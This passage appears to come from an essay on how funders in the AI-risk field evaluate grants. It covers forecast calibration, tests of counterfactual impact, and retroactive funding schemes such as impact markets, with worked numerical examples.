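Evaluators who write down what a grant will achieve, with probabilities, can later check how often they were right. Longview makes such forecasts for some grants, but Townsend found that they were optional and that Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. Funders tend to renew grants that went well, so the forecasts Longview checks probably come mostly from its successes. The auditors used public information to check one older set of forecasts and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview predicted.

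Open Philanthropy's *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022) scored more than 700 forecasts that staff had made about grants in all the organization's causes. It found them reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events staff thought 70% likely happened roughly 70% of the time. This is good evidence that staff understood their grantees but weaker evidence that they chose well, because a grantmaker can correctly predict how many people a group will hire and still misjudge whether the group matters.

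Funds could also test their counterfactual effect by forecasting whether the projects they reject will go ahead anyway. If managers reject twenty projects and give each a 30% chance of going ahead without their money, about six should do so. If fifteen do, other funding is easier to find than the managers believed, and they have been overrating the difference their own grants make. Checking would take an afternoon of searching and a few emails. No fund in this field appears to have published such a check.

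### Paying for results afterwards

A funder can also wait and pay for what a project achieved. Investors cover the costs at the start, and the funder later pays them what the results seem to be worth. Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has a one in four chance of results for which the funder would pay $100,000. An investor can expect $25,000 back on average, so the project goes ahead, and the funder doesn't have to predict whether it will succeed.

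The buyer still has to judge results, and for AI risk those are papers, hires and laws, whose link to catastrophe is as uncertain as before. Investors may also back harmful gambles, because they can't lose more than they put in. Suppose a $20,000 project has an even chance of doing $100,000 worth of good or $300,000 worth of harm. On average it does $100,000 of harm, but an investor can expect to receive $50,000 and would back it. Buyers can avoid this by paying only what a sensible person would have expected the project to achieve at the start. That rewards good decisions instead of good outcomes, but it requires the judgement that paying afterwards was meant to spare buyers.

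Astral Codex Ten and Manifund ran a $20,000 trial market with forecasting projects in 2023, and a larger market followed. *The Long Term Future Fund*, an index of the blog's posts, lists the LTFF as one of the larger market's five partners. There seems to be no public record of what the LTFF bought, if anything. The longest-running system of this kind in the field is SFF's impact futures, but it rewards Speculators just a few months after their grants, when most of the projects have hardly begun.
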